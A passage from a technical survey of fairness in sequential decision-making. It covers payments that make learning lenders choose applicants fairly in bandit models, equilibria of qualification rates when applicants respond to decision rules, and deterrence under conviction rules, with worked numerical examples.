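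With δ at 5 per cent, the offer is about 1.54 after 100 loans to each applicant and 0.20 after 10,000 to each. It is above 1 for roughly the first 540 rounds, so no lender could refuse it then. If the lender never refuses, the payments total about 7,100 over 20,000 rounds, or 0.36 per round. Ignoring logarithms, the total payment and the regret are both of order √T.

The growth is the same as with full information, but the principal pays far more at any given time. In the earlier example of Carla and David, a principal with the records paid 0.04 per round on average. With intervals of the same size, a principal without the records would pay about 0.28 in every round, whichever applicant the coin picked. The payments also take a long time to stop. If one applicant's average is 0.2 above the other's, the lender won't refuse an offer until each has had about 9,600 loans.

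### Allowing a limited number of unfair rounds

With three or more applicants, the principal can avoid paying 1 in every round if it accepts some unfair rounds. Kannan and his co-authors give a scheme in which the number of unfair rounds is of order k² ln(k/δ), however long the process runs, and the total cost is of order √(k³T), up to logarithmic factors. The principal doesn't know where the intervals are, so it can't identify the top chain of overlapping intervals and instead keeps an active set that is sure to contain it.

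1. The active set starts with all k applicants.
2. In an ordinary round, the principal draws a member of the set at random and offers 4mx for choosing them, where m is the number of members and x is the confidence width of the member with the fewest loans. It offers nothing for anyone else.
3. If the lender refuses, the principal searches for a smaller set. It offers nothing for one round, and the lender's choice, who must have the highest average, becomes the first member of the new set.
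4. In every further round of the search, the principal raises the payment by 2x for each old member who isn't yet in the new set. If the lender picks one of them, that person joins, and their payment stays where it is. The search ends when the lender picks someone who has already joined.

Suppose Carla, David and Emil have averages of 0.70, 0.67 and 0.40, and x is 0.02. The ordinary offer is 4 × 3 × 0.02, or 0.24, which lifts Emil only to 0.64. When the principal draws him, the lender refuses and picks Carla. In the search, the lender first picks Carla without a payment. The principal then offers 0.04 for each of the other two. This lifts David to 0.71, so the lender picks him and he joins the new set with Carla. Emil's payment rises to 0.08, which lifts him only to 0.48, and the lender picks David again. The new set is therefore Carla and David. Emil's average is more than 2x, or 0.04, below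 theirs, so his true mean must be lower, and leaving him out is fair.

A round is unfair when Emil is still in the set but the payment is too small to make the lender choose him. Carla then gets the loan whether the principal draws her or Emil, so her chance is two in three and David's is one in three, even though he may be just as good. The principal draws Emil at least once in k rounds on average, and the lender's refusal shows that the payment is too small. Each search therefore takes at most about k rounds, and there are at most about k searches.

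The guarantee is for very long runs. With three applicants and δ at 5 per cent, the ordinary offer stays above 1 for about the first 44,000 rounds, compared with about 970 for the corresponding bound under full information. Until then, the principal pays as much as Theorem 3.1 would require and learns nothing. Reaching a width of 0.02, as in the example, takes more than 300,000 loans to each applicant.

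### Groups whose applicants change every round

Even this compromise fails in the contextual case, where each round brings new applicants whose features the principal can't see. Kannan and his co-authors let an adversary choose those features. Their Theorem 5.1 applies when the number of groups, k, is at least three. For any payment scheme and any small number η, there are groups for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every round is either unfair or has an expected cost of at least (1 − η)(k − 1)/k.

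Suppose there are three groups and one feature, and the true weight is 0.9 in every group. An applicant with a feature of 0.2 has an expected reward of 0.18 in any group. The lender estimates the weights as 0.91 for group A, 0.90 for B and 0.89 for C. The principal knows all these numbers and offers the lender 0.5 for choosing the applicant from a randomly drawn group.

The adversary now sends applicants with a feature of 0.2 from groups B and C, whom the lender rates at 0.18 and 0.178, and an applicant from group A, whom the lender rates at 0.68. A payment of 0.5 raises B's applicant to 0.68, level with A's, and the lender accepts it. The same payment raises C's applicant only to 0.678, so the lender picks A's. B's applicant therefore has a one in three chance of being picked and C's has none, although they are equally good. Offering 0.51 would not have solved the problem, because the adversary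 could have sent a slightly better applicant from group A.

With fixed merits, the principal learned something from an unfair round that it could use later. Here it already knew everything except who would apply that day, which changes every round. To be safe whoever applies, it must offer nearly 1, except when it has drawn the group with the highest estimated weight, for which a smaller offer may be enough. This is why, as η shrinks, the minimum cost approaches (k − 1)/k rather than 1, which is two thirds for three groups and 0.9 for ten.

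### What access to the records is worth

These are the growth rates of the total payments, without logarithmic factors.

| | The principal sees the lender's records | The principal sees only who gets each loan |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed applicants | √T, every round fair | √T, every round fair |
| k ≥ 3 fixed applicants | √(k³T), every round fair | T if every round must be fair; √(k³T) with about k² unfair rounds |
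| k ≥ 3 groups, d features | d√(k³T), every round fair | The cost, the number of unfair rounds, or both grow in proportion to T |

The bottom row is probably closest to real lending, where most applicants are new. In that case, a regulator can't make up for missing information with a budget that grows more slowly than the number of loans. In the example with groups A, B and C, the principal knew the true weights and the lender's estimates, and the general proof also allows for this. A yearly audit of how past loans turned out would therefore not be enough, because the regulator would need to see current applicants' files in time to set the payments. A platform that hosts the applications has those files but may not know the rewards, and the 2017 paper has no result for that combination.

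The records also have to be accurate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, consider sellers or advertisers who tamper with the ratings that a platform learns from. They show that tampering can cause unfair decisions in a constant share of rounds without changing how fast regret grows, even if the total amount of tampering hardly grows with T. Favoring one of two nearly equal applicants barely changes the decision-maker's earnings, so a regulator that watched only lenders' earnings wouldn't notice the unfairness.

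### Reading refusals when lenders differ

A principal who can't see what each option is worth to an agent can still find the right payment if the agent already knows. Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*. The principal finds the necessary payment for each option by binary search, offering one half first, then one quarter if the agent accepts or three quarters if the agent refuses, and so on. For a run of a million rounds, 20 offers per option are enough to find the payment to within two millionths.

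*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) considers an agent that is still learning and picks the option with the highest sum of average reward and payment, as the lender does in the 2017 model. The principal again can't see the agent's rewards, and its regret is still of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. In both papers, the principal can learn by trial and error because it wants only the best return for itself and it doesn't matter who loses out when an agent refuses an offer. A payer that must ensure fairness in every round can't learn this way.

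Trial and error also gets harder when agents differ, a possibility the 2017 model excludes by treating all lenders as one. On a website with thousands of lenders, someone might refuse a payment because of a prejudice or to try something different. In the scheme for two applicants, one such refusal ends the payments for good, perhaps long before anyone knows which applicant is better. The principal would have to wait for several refusals before stopping the payments. Liu and Ratliff similarly repeat each test for agents who sometimes experiment, and their regret bound rises to order T to the power two thirds.

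Liu, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals*, give an example with just two types of agent and three options in which the principal's regret grows in proportion to T, the number of rounds. The best payment is between 0.70 and 0.71. If the principal pays slightly less, it loses the agents it wanted to attract, and if it pays slightly more, it also attracts the other type, at a loss. The exact payment earns it at least 0.416 per round and any other at most 0.3, but the principal can't find the exact payment. If agents' choices respond gradually to payments, the regret falls to order T^(2/3). A gradual response seems a better description of a crowd of lenders, but Liu and colleagues don't examine whether the choices are fair.

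The figure of 1 in Theorem 3.1 also depends on how much lenders value money. A lender who valued it at half the standard rate could refuse any payment below 2, and without the records, the principal can't tell such a lender from one who thinks highly of another applicant. Some applications may not allow payments at all. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) notes that whether payments can be used to encourage exploration depends on each application's legal and ethical constraints.

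A regulator with partial information cannot persuade lenders with information instead of paying them, because it sees no outcomes and so has nothing to tell them. The principal in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) sees every outcome, but its agents may know things it doesn't, as when a driver has heard a traffic report that the navigation app lacks. In one of the paper's examples, each agent has an even chance of having privately seen all past results. Plain recommendations then fail, with regret proportional to T, but the principal can still get agents to explore by sending more carefully designed messages.

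### If applicants arrive at random, or lenders look ahead

Theorem 5.1 relies on an adversary who picks the worst possible applicants in every round. Kannan and his co-authors left open whether a principal with partial information could do better if features came from an unknown probability distribution. They thought it might, but noted that their method for fixed applicants doesn't carry over directly.

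Some of the same authors soon showed that random variation in applicants' features helps with learning. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lets an adversary choose the features but then adds a little random noise to them. A short-sighted decision-maker then has regret of order √T without any payments. If all applicants share one set of weights, the decision-maker needs no initial data. If each group has its own weights, as in the 2017 model, it needs a "warm start" of some past loans to every group, or it may fail permanently. The number of loans needed depends on the size of the noise and on the groups' weights, but not on T. For shared weights, *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) shows that with this kind of variation, short-sighted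 choice does almost as well as any algorithm could on the same problem.

Low regret and fairness may be connected here, though they are different. A lender who has learned every group's weights well will misrank two applicants only if they are nearly equal, and with random features such mistakes should become rarer over time. The number of unfair rounds might then grow more slowly than T even if nobody pays the lender. The 2018 paper doesn't prove this. It bounds regret but gives no guarantee of how well the lender learns the weights of groups that rarely have the best applicant.

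*Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (Agrawal and Tulabandhula, 2020) proposes creating the randomness through the payments themselves. The platform sets random payments and penalties before it sees the current user's features, which an adversary may choose. The paper derives bounds of order √T for both regret and total payments. The payment bound looks optimistic because it lets penalties cancel payments, whereas users will tend to choose options that carry a payment. The platform also sees the features and rewards afterwards, and it is not required to be fair.

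Zhang and Wang combine random features with a strict fairness requirement, under which the ranking must be right for every applicant who could have turned up, as well as for those who did. They find that this raises the best achievable regret from order log T to order log² T, because a fair decision-maker must keep choosing at random until it is sure who is better. That is a small increase, but their decision-maker sees all the data and makes the choices itself. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have settled the original question, which combines random features, hidden results and a fairness requirement.

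The 2017 paper also covers lenders that give later rounds some weight. In the scheme for two applicants, a refusal ends the payments, so such a lender has a reason to keep accepting. A patient lender would accept until the offer had fallen to around half the gap between the averages. The lottery would remain fair, but it would last longer and cost more than it should. In the scheme for three or more applicants, a lender might turn down a payment it would otherwise take, hoping for a higher one in the next round of the search.

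Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) give a partial answer in *Learning to Lead*. Their agent discounts future rewards, and the principal sees neither the agent's actions nor their rewards. The principal waits before acting on what it learns, so the agent gains little from misleading it. If the agent values each round at 90 per cent of the one before, a benefit 50 rounds away is worth about half a per cent of the same benefit now, and the agent behaves almost as if it were short-sighted. The principal's regret is again of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. But the paper doesn't require fairness, and a principal that did would have to rely on old information in every round it needed to keep fair.

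## When applicants decide whether to become qualified

In the lending models above, payments change who gets a loan but not who would repay it. In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Liu and colleagues let people choose whether to become qualified before they apply, for instance by taking extra courses before college or by finding steady work before asking for a loan. Becoming qualified has a cost, C, which includes time as well as money and differs from person to person. Everyone the decision-maker accepts receives a reward, w, such as a salary, whether or not they are qualified.

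Someone who invests has a chance of acceptance equal to the true positive rate (TPR), so they can expect w × TPR − C. Someone who doesn't invest has a chance equal to the false positive rate (FPR) and can expect w × FPR. Investing therefore pays if

w(TPR − FPR) > C.

Let G(x) be the share of the group whose cost is below x. The group's qualification rate, q, is then

q = G( w(TPR − FPR) ).

The rule's responsiveness, TPR − FPR, is how much a person's own investment changes their chance of acceptance. If w is 1 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the qualification rate equals the responsiveness.

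| True positive rate | False positive rate | Qualification rate | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 59% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A high acceptance rate alone gives nobody a reason to invest. An employer that hires everyone pays the same salary to people who studied and people who didn't, so nobody studies. The rules in the second and third rows lead to the same qualification rate, although one accepts more than twice as many people as the other.

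The condition depends on unqualified people keeping the full reward. If an employer dismissed unqualified hires after they had received half the reward, the incentive to invest under the second rule would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 instead of 0.4.

### How the decision-maker responds

The decision-maker gains an amount V from each qualified person it accepts and loses L on each unqualified one. For a group that makes up a share n of the applicants, its profit is

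n × [ V × TPR × q − L × FPR × (1 − q) ].

It sums this across the groups and picks the rule with the highest total, using the qualification rates of the latest batch. The next batch responds to that rule, and the process repeats. An equilibrium is a set of qualification rates that this process leaves unchanged.

Even a single group can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose an employer uses a test with three possible results. Qualified applicants pass 40 per cent of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Unqualified applicants get an unclear result 30 per cent of the time and otherwise fail. The employer gains 1 from a qualified hire and loses 2 on an unqualified one. It will hire everyone who passes and nobody who fails, so it only has to decide about applicants with unclear results. If q is the share of applicants who are qualified, hiring those with unclear results gains 0.6q and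 loses 2 × 0.3 × (1 − q), so it is worthwhile if more than half of all applicants are qualified.

In this example, w is 1 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the employer hires people with unclear results, the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0.3, so 70 per cent of the next batch will qualify and the employer will keep the lenient rule. If it rejects them, the true positive rate is 0.4 and the false positive rate is 0, so only 40 per cent will qualify and it will keep the strict rule. A group that starts at 55 per cent therefore ends up at 70, and one that starts at 45 ends up at 40. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury used a model of this kind in 1993 to study how negative stereotypes can persist.

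Liu and colleagues extend this result to rules that use any number of features, as long as no combination of features guarantees that someone is qualified. The decision-maker rejects everyone if almost nobody is qualified and accepts everyone if everybody is. In both cases responsiveness is zero, so nobody in the next batch invests. If responsiveness changes continuously with the qualification rate, and some rate in between leads to a higher one in the next round, there are at least two equilibria with some qualified people. One is where the rate switches from falling between rounds to rising, and the other is where it stops rising.

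Let β(q) be the responsiveness of the best rule when the qualification rate is q. One round multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by about w × G′(wβ) × β′(q). If the absolute value of this product is below 1, the deviation shrinks to zero over repeated rounds and the equilibrium is stable. This condition follows from the chain rule, but it differs from the inequality printed in the paper.

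### What each side overlooks

The strict employer in the example earns 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 per applicant. Under the lenient rule, with 70 per cent of applicants qualified, it would earn 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.52, more than three times as much. It never finds this out, because it judges the lenient rule by the latest batch of applicants. Only 40 per cent of them are qualified, so the lenient rule would have earned 0.04 per applicant on that batch.

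This makes the employer myopic. In the model, the next batch sees the rule before investing, so switching would raise the employer's earnings at once. In practice, a degree takes years, so an employer that switched would earn 0.04 per applicant instead of 0.16 until enough new graduates arrived.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) develops a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. It distinguishes two goals that the employer confuses, stability and optimality. A rule is stable if it is the best one for the population it produces, so the employer has no reason to refit it. A rule is optimal if it gives the best result of any rule once people have responded to it. Both of the employer's rules are stable, but only the lenient one is optimal.

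Looking ahead can also make a firm stricter. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), applicants can also raise their scores without becoming qualified, and a firm that anticipates this sets a higher threshold than one that doesn't. Where real improvement is feasible, the short-sighted firm's lower threshold leads many unqualified applicants to game the score instead of improving.

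Applicants are myopic in a weaker sense. Each person applies once, under a rule they have already seen, so only the current round affects them. They ignore their effect on the next rule, which is negligible for any one person. But if more than half of a batch invested despite the strict rule, the employer would switch to the lenient one. Some of those who invested would lose more than they gained, and the next batch would get the benefit.

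### If the assessment is perfect, or nearly so

These traps disappear if some available rule accepts every qualified person and nobody else. That rule is the most profitable one whenever anyone is qualified, and its responsiveness is 1. Every group therefore reaches a qualification rate of G(w), the highest possible. In the only other equilibrium, nobody is qualified and the decision-maker accepts no one.

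Liu and colleagues also prove a version for a single group and a rule that makes a few mistakes. Suppose V and L are both 1, and some rule accepts at least 98 per cent of qualified people and at most 2 per cent of unqualified people. If 20 per cent of applicants are qualified, this rule earns at least 0.2 × 0.98 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.18 per applicant. The decision-maker may choose a different rule, but only if it also earns at least 0.18. Since the most any rule can earn is 0.20, the chosen rule must have a responsiveness of at least 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. With w at 0.7 and evenly spread costs, at least 63 per cent of the next batch will invest, compared with 70 per cent under perfect assessment. The same bound holds in every later round, and for any starting rate between 20 and 80 per cent.

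In general, suppose the error rates are at most ε, the starting rate is between s and 1 − s, and the reward is large enough to keep the process within that range. Then the final rate is at least G(w(1 − ε/s)). This guaranteed minimum falls quickly as errors grow. In the same example, error rates of 10 per cent reduce it from 63 to 35 per cent.

### One threshold for two groups

Even a decision-maker who can assess each group perfectly may have no single rule that works for both. Microsoft Research's *When bias begets bias*, a blog post by the paper's lead author, illustrates this with a university that admits students by their score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Students in one group are qualified if they score above 1200, and students in the other if they score above 1500. The university starts with a threshold of 1400, which turns away many qualified students from the first group.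 Fewer members of that group then invest in becoming qualified, so fewer of the applicants between 1200 and 1500 are qualified the next year. The university responds by raising the threshold to 1500, which gives the first group even less reason to invest.

In the paper's mathematical version, scores range from 0 to 1. Members of group 1 are qualified if they score above h₁, and members of group 2 are qualified if they score above a higher cut-off, h₂. Within each group, qualified people's scores are spread evenly between the cut-off and 1, and unqualified people's scores are spread evenly between 0 and the cut-off. The decision-maker must use one threshold, h, for everyone.

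For any threshold between the two cut-offs, the decision-maker accepts no unqualified members of group 1 but rejects some qualified ones, which gives a responsiveness of (1 − h)/(1 − h₁). It accepts every qualified member of group 2 and some unqualified ones, for a responsiveness of h/h₂. With evenly spread costs, the qualification rates are therefore

q₁ = w(1 − h)/(1 − h₁) and q₂ = wh/h₂.

Raising the threshold slightly excludes some qualified members of group 1, in proportion to q₁/(1 − h₁), and some unqualified members of group 2, in proportion to (1 − q₂)/h₂. Liu and colleagues assume that n₁V = n₂L, so that these losses and gains carry equal weight. The decision-maker therefore raises the threshold if

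(1 − q₂)/h₂ > q₁/(1 − h₁)

and lowers it if the inequality goes the other way. Neither side depends on where the threshold currently is, so the decision-maker always goes all the way to h₁ or h₂ unless the two sides are exactly equal.

Suppose h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 0.8 and w is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, 50 per cent of group 1 and 31 per cent of group 2 become qualified. The left side of the inequality is 0.6875/0.8 = 0.86 and the right side is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the threshold stays at 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, the rates are 20 and 50 per cent. The left side is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the right side is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the threshold stays at 0.8. The two sides are equal only at a threshold of 0.615, where both rates are 38.5 per cent.

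| Threshold | Qualified in group 1 | Qualified in group 2 | Stable | Profit per pair of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% | yes | 0.555 |
| 0.615 | 38.5% | 38.5% | no | 0.538 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 50% | yes | 0.580 |

The last column assumes groups of equal size and V = L = 1, and counts one applicant from each group. The balanced equilibrium is unstable because the decision-maker is indifferent there between all thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8. If the share of qualified people in group 1 rose by one percentage point, the decision-maker would lower the threshold to 0.5, and the rates would move to 50 and 31 per cent and stay there. The decision-maker also has no reason to preserve the balance, since it earns the least at that equilibrium. Its profit is highest at 0.8, although more people become qualified at 0.5.

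At 0.615, the balanced rule has a true positive rate of 77 per cent in group 1 and 100 per cent in group 2, and false positive rates of 0 and 23 per cent. The true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 77 percentage points in both groups, which is enough to give them the same incentive to invest. Liu and colleagues describe the rule as having the same true and false positive rates in both groups, which is incorrect in this case.

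### Rules that alternate for ever

Now let h₁ be 0.3, h₂ be 0.6 and w be 0.7. At a threshold of 0.3, the qualification rates are 70 and 35 per cent. The left side of the inequality is 0.65/0.6 = 1.08 and the right side is 0.7/0.7 = 1, so the decision-maker raises the threshold to 0.6. The rates then change to 40 and 70 per cent. The left side becomes 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and the right side 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, so the decision-maker lowers the threshold back to 0.3. The threshold alternates between these two values for ever, because each one produces a population for which the other is better.

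Substituting the qualification rates into the inequality gives the general conditions. The lower threshold is stable if

w > h₂(1 − h₁) / (h₂² + h₁(1 − h₁)),

and the higher one if

w < (1 − h₁)² / (h₂(1 − h₂) + (1 − h₁)²).

In the first example these bounds are 0.45 and 0.61, and w lies between them, so both thresholds are stable. In the second, the lower threshold is stable only if w is above 0.74 and the higher one only if w is below 0.67, so neither is stable at w = 0.7. Proposition 4.1 of the paper appears to have the two bounds the wrong way round. As printed, it would imply two stable equilibria in the second example, which has none. The version that Liu and colleagues published in 2020 has the same error. The proof in the appendix gives the bounds in the right order, but it assumes that h₂ is greater than 1 − h₁, which is true in the first example but not in the second.

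The cycle depends on everyone responding at once. If only a tenth of each group were replaced every round, and the rest kept their qualifications, the threshold would still switch between 0.3 and 0.6, but both qualification rates would soon stay within about two percentage points of 54 per cent, the balanced rate. Gradual change would therefore bring the groups close to equality here, but not in the first example, where the decision-maker has no reason to leave either threshold. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) also models gradual change, with more successful strategies spreading through the populations of institutions and users, and its baseline case settles down instead of cycling.

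The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives conditions under which repeated refitting must converge to a single stable rule. The decision-maker's loss must be smooth and curve upward by at least a certain amount around its best rule, and the population must not react too strongly to small changes in the rule. If any of these conditions fails, convergence is not guaranteed. In the two-threshold model, profit changes linearly between the cut-offs, so it lacks the necessary curvature, and refitting converges in one example but not in the other.

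### Two groups that are mirror images

In the threshold model, the score treats the groups differently from the start. Liu and colleagues also consider two equally large groups with no built-in disadvantage. Each applicant has several features, which follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero. In each group, a line through the centre separates qualified from unqualified people, but the two lines point in different directions. For example, people writing letters of recommendation may emphasise different traits for qualified men and qualified women. The decision-maker must use one line for everybody.

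Suppose the groups' lines are 60 degrees apart. If the decision-maker adopts group 1's line, it assesses that group perfectly. In group 2, it rejects a third of the qualified people and accepts a third of the unqualified, since 60 degrees is a third of a half-turn. Responsiveness is then 1 in group 1 and 1/3 in group 2. If w is 0.6 and costs are evenly spread, 60 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 2 become qualified. With a line halfway between the two, 40 per cent of each group would become qualified.

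The result depends on which mistakes harm the decision-maker more. If it gains more from accepting a qualified applicant than it loses from accepting an unqualified one, mistakes do the most harm in the group with more qualified people. The decision-maker therefore adopts that group's line, which keeps the group ahead. There are two stable equilibria, each favoring one group, and the halfway line is unstable, so any difference between the groups in the first round determines which one stays ahead.

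If the decision-maker loses more by accepting an unqualified applicant than it earns by accepting a qualified one, mistakes cost it most in the group with fewer qualified people. It therefore adopts that group's cutoff. That group then overtakes the other, and the decision-maker switches back in the next round. The share of qualified people in each group alternates between 60 and 20 per cent. Lending seems closer to this second case, because a lender usually loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan.

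If one group's investment costs are high enough, the decision-maker may always prefer the other group's line. Suppose that costs in group 1 range evenly from 0 to 4 instead of from 0 to 1, and that the decision-maker again cares more about finding qualified people than about avoiding unqualified ones. Even with a perfect rule, only 15 per cent of group 1 would become qualified, which is less than the 20 per cent that group 2 reaches under the wrong rule. The decision-maker therefore always prefers group 2's line. Group 1 ends up with 5 per cent qualified and group 2 with 60 per cent, a twelvefold gap that results from a fourfold difference in costs.

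### A simulation with credit scores

Liu and colleagues then ran their model on credit-score data from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). The report describes the scores as TransRisk scores, a product of the credit bureau TransUnion, though researchers usually call them "FICO scores". The Federal Reserve drew the records of 301,536 anonymous people in June 2003, updated them in December 2004, and matched them with demographic information from the Social Security Administration. Liu and colleagues count someone as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account.

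The Federal Reserve found that in every group, borrowers with higher scores defaulted less. But Black borrowers had worse repayment records on average than others with similar scores, and Asian borrowers had better ones. The Federal Reserve had no data on wealth, employment history or education, which might have explained these differences.

Liu and colleagues fitted two smooth curves for each of four groups (white, Black, Asian and Hispanic), one to the scores of people who repaid and one to the scores of those who didn't. The curves overlap heavily in every group, so a lender would make many mistakes even with a separate threshold for each group. The researchers then assumed that applicants could invest, at a cost, in gaining the means to repay, that those who did so would always repay, and that everyone else would default. The scores are real, but the investment decisions and their costs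 are invented, and the researchers warn against treating the results as policy advice.

With costs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and w at 1, the lender's choice between one threshold and separate ones made little difference. Separate thresholds raised the final repayment rates of the white and Asian groups and lowered those of the Black and Hispanic groups, each by less than three percentage points.

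Larger differences appeared when costs clustered around two values. The clusters were at 0.57 and 0.74 in a run with only the Asian and Hispanic groups, and at 0.57 and 0.63 in another. When many people have nearly the same cost, a small change in responsiveness can lead a large part of the group to invest or to stop. The authors chose these clusters so that one of the groups would have several stable equilibria under separate thresholds. The final outcome then depended on the starting rate, and if that rate was very low or very high, one group ended up investing much less under its own threshold than under a shared one.

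A third experiment varied the average cost for the Black group and kept it at 0.6 for the others. Lowering the Black group's average cost to about 0.35 raised its final rate, but lowering it further reduced the rate. At 0.30, with separate thresholds, the rate cycled instead of settling, and the graph shows its average over that cycle.

A simpler case shows how low investment costs can cause cycles. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the best threshold is 1 − q, so the lender becomes more lenient as more people qualify. This threshold is best if V equals L, the number of qualified people at each score is proportional to the score, and the number of unqualified people is proportional to 1 minus the score. Responsiveness is then 2q(1 − q), which is highest when half the group is qualified. If the reward equals the highest cost anyone faces, the qualification rate settles at 50 per cent. If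 the reward is 1.6 times the highest cost, the rate alternates between 51 and 80 per cent. When 80 per cent are qualified, the lender accepts 64 per cent of unqualified applicants, so many people stop investing.

Zhang and colleagues also found cycles in a model where people don't weigh costs and benefits. A person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now and on the decision they receive. They simulated this with the COMPAS data, with jail as the positive decision, using 125 combinations of these chances. When jail made later reoffending less likely, the reoffending rate oscillated in 29 per cent of cases, because a fall in reoffending leads to fewer jail sentences and then to more reoffending. The rate never oscillated when jail made reoffending more likely. They also used the credit data to simulate a setting where getting a loan helps people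 to repay in future. The Black group always ended up with a lower repayment rate than the white group, even if both groups responded to decisions in the same way.

### What applicants and decision-makers must know

The investment condition assumes that applicants know their own group's true and false positive rates. Liu and colleagues suggest that people judge their chances by what happened to others in their group. To estimate the rates this way, an applicant must know who was qualified as well as who got a loan or a job, and most people know only a few cases. If the true rates are 0.8 and 0.1, w is 1 and everyone's cost is 0.65, investing is worthwhile for everyone. But if each person estimates the rates from five qualified and five unqualified acquaintances, only 54 per cent will see a large enough difference to invest.

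*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) studies people who can't see the rule and try to infer it from friends and acquaintances who applied earlier. Groups then differ in what they know about the rule. Even if the decision-maker picks the rule that is best for all groups taken together, the true quality of some groups can get worse. In many natural cases, though, every group can improve as much as possible at the same time. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025), applicants treat what they see as uncertain evidence and update their beliefs accordingly. How unequal the groups become still depends on how far their information overlaps.

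The model also assumes that, within a group, a person's cost is unrelated to their score. But a student from a wealthy family may find college cheaper and also have a better application. Suppose half of a group has costs between 0 and 0.5 and a true positive rate of 0.95, while the other half has costs between 0.5 and 1 and a true positive rate of 0.65. The false positive rate is 0.1 for both, and w is 1. Using the average true positive rate of 0.8, the model would predict a qualification rate of 70 per cent. The actual rate would be 55 per cent, because everyone in the first half invests but only a tenth of the second half does. People in the second half would also overestimate their chances if they relied on past results, because 92 per cent of the group's qualified members were accepted, but someone from the second half who invests has only a 65 per cent chance.

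The reward also differs between applicants. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, study a contest in which applicants compete for a limited number of places and one group expects to gain less from winning. They cite the American pay gap as one reason for such expectations, since women earned 83.1 per cent of what men earned in 2021. For example, two groups might be equal in size and ability, but the value their members put on a place is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first group and between 0 and 0.8 in the second. If there are places for a fifth of all applicants, competition raises the effort needed to 0.71, the level at which only a fifth think a place is worth it. The places then go to 29 per cent of the first group and 11 per cent of the second, although the selection ignores group membership. The model of Liu and colleagues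 leaves out this effect because it has no limit on the number of places.

Some people can't become qualified however much they invest. Liu and colleagues mention a good business owner who defaults because of an economic shock. They consider their assumption more reasonable for hiring, where training usually makes people more competent.

Finally, they assume that the decision-maker has unlimited data on everyone. They suggest accepting a few applicants at random to correct for selective labels, but small samples would still produce errors. In the first two-threshold example, suppose the decision-maker estimates the qualification rates from 100 randomly chosen people in each group. At a threshold of 0.5, chance errors would lead it to switch to 0.8 about once in nine rounds. At 0.8, they would lead it to switch back only about once in 70. Both equilibria are stable in theory, but the threshold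 would be at 0.8, which favors group 2, in nearly nine rounds out of ten.

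## Equal error rates as equal incentives

The employers and lenders in the last section cared about qualifications only because qualified people brought in more profit. Other decision-makers care about conduct itself. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, study a society that sets its conviction rule to minimize crime. They show that if the evidence is equally informative about everyone, the best rule has equal error rates in every group, even if whoever sets it doesn't care about fairness.

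### How a rule for convicting people changes the crime rate

An adjudicator announces the rule, and each person then decides whether to commit a crime. The adjudicator sees each person's group and a signal, a number that tends to be higher for guilty people, but never the crime itself.

Someone who commits a crime gains ρ, and someone who doesn't gains ω, such as wages from a legal job. Anyone the adjudicator finds guilty pays a penalty κ, whether or not they did it. These amounts vary from person to person, and their distribution can differ between groups, for instance because one group has fewer legal jobs open to it.

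A "positive" decision here is a guilty verdict, so the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) are the shares of guilty and of innocent people whom the adjudicator convicts. A person commits the crime if

ρ − κ × TPR ≥ ω − κ × FPR,

which is the same as

TPR − FPR ≤ (ρ − ω)/κ.

The left side is the rule's responsiveness, which Jung and colleagues call the disincentive and write as Δ. The right side is the person's gain from crime as a fraction of the penalty. A group's crime rate is H(Δ), the share of its members for whom this fraction is at least Δ. This inequality is the investment condition from the last section, with staying innocent as the investment.

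Someone who would gain 3 from a crime and 1 from a legal job gains 2 more from the crime, which is 0.2 of a penalty of 10. A court that convicts 70 per cent of the guilty and 30 per cent of the innocent has a responsiveness of 0.4, the difference between the two rates. This is greater than 0.2, so the court deters this person. A court that convicted everyone would have a responsiveness of zero and would not deter them, just as an employer that hires everyone gives nobody a reason to study.

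### Why the best rule has one threshold

The adjudicator can set a separate rule for each group, so it minimises total crime by minimising crime in each group. H never rises as Δ rises, so this means making Δ as large as possible. Let f_c(s) and f_i(s) be the densities of the signal s among guilty and innocent people, and let β(s) be the chance that the adjudicator convicts someone with that signal. Then

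Δ = ∫ [f_c(s) − f_i(s)] β(s) ds.

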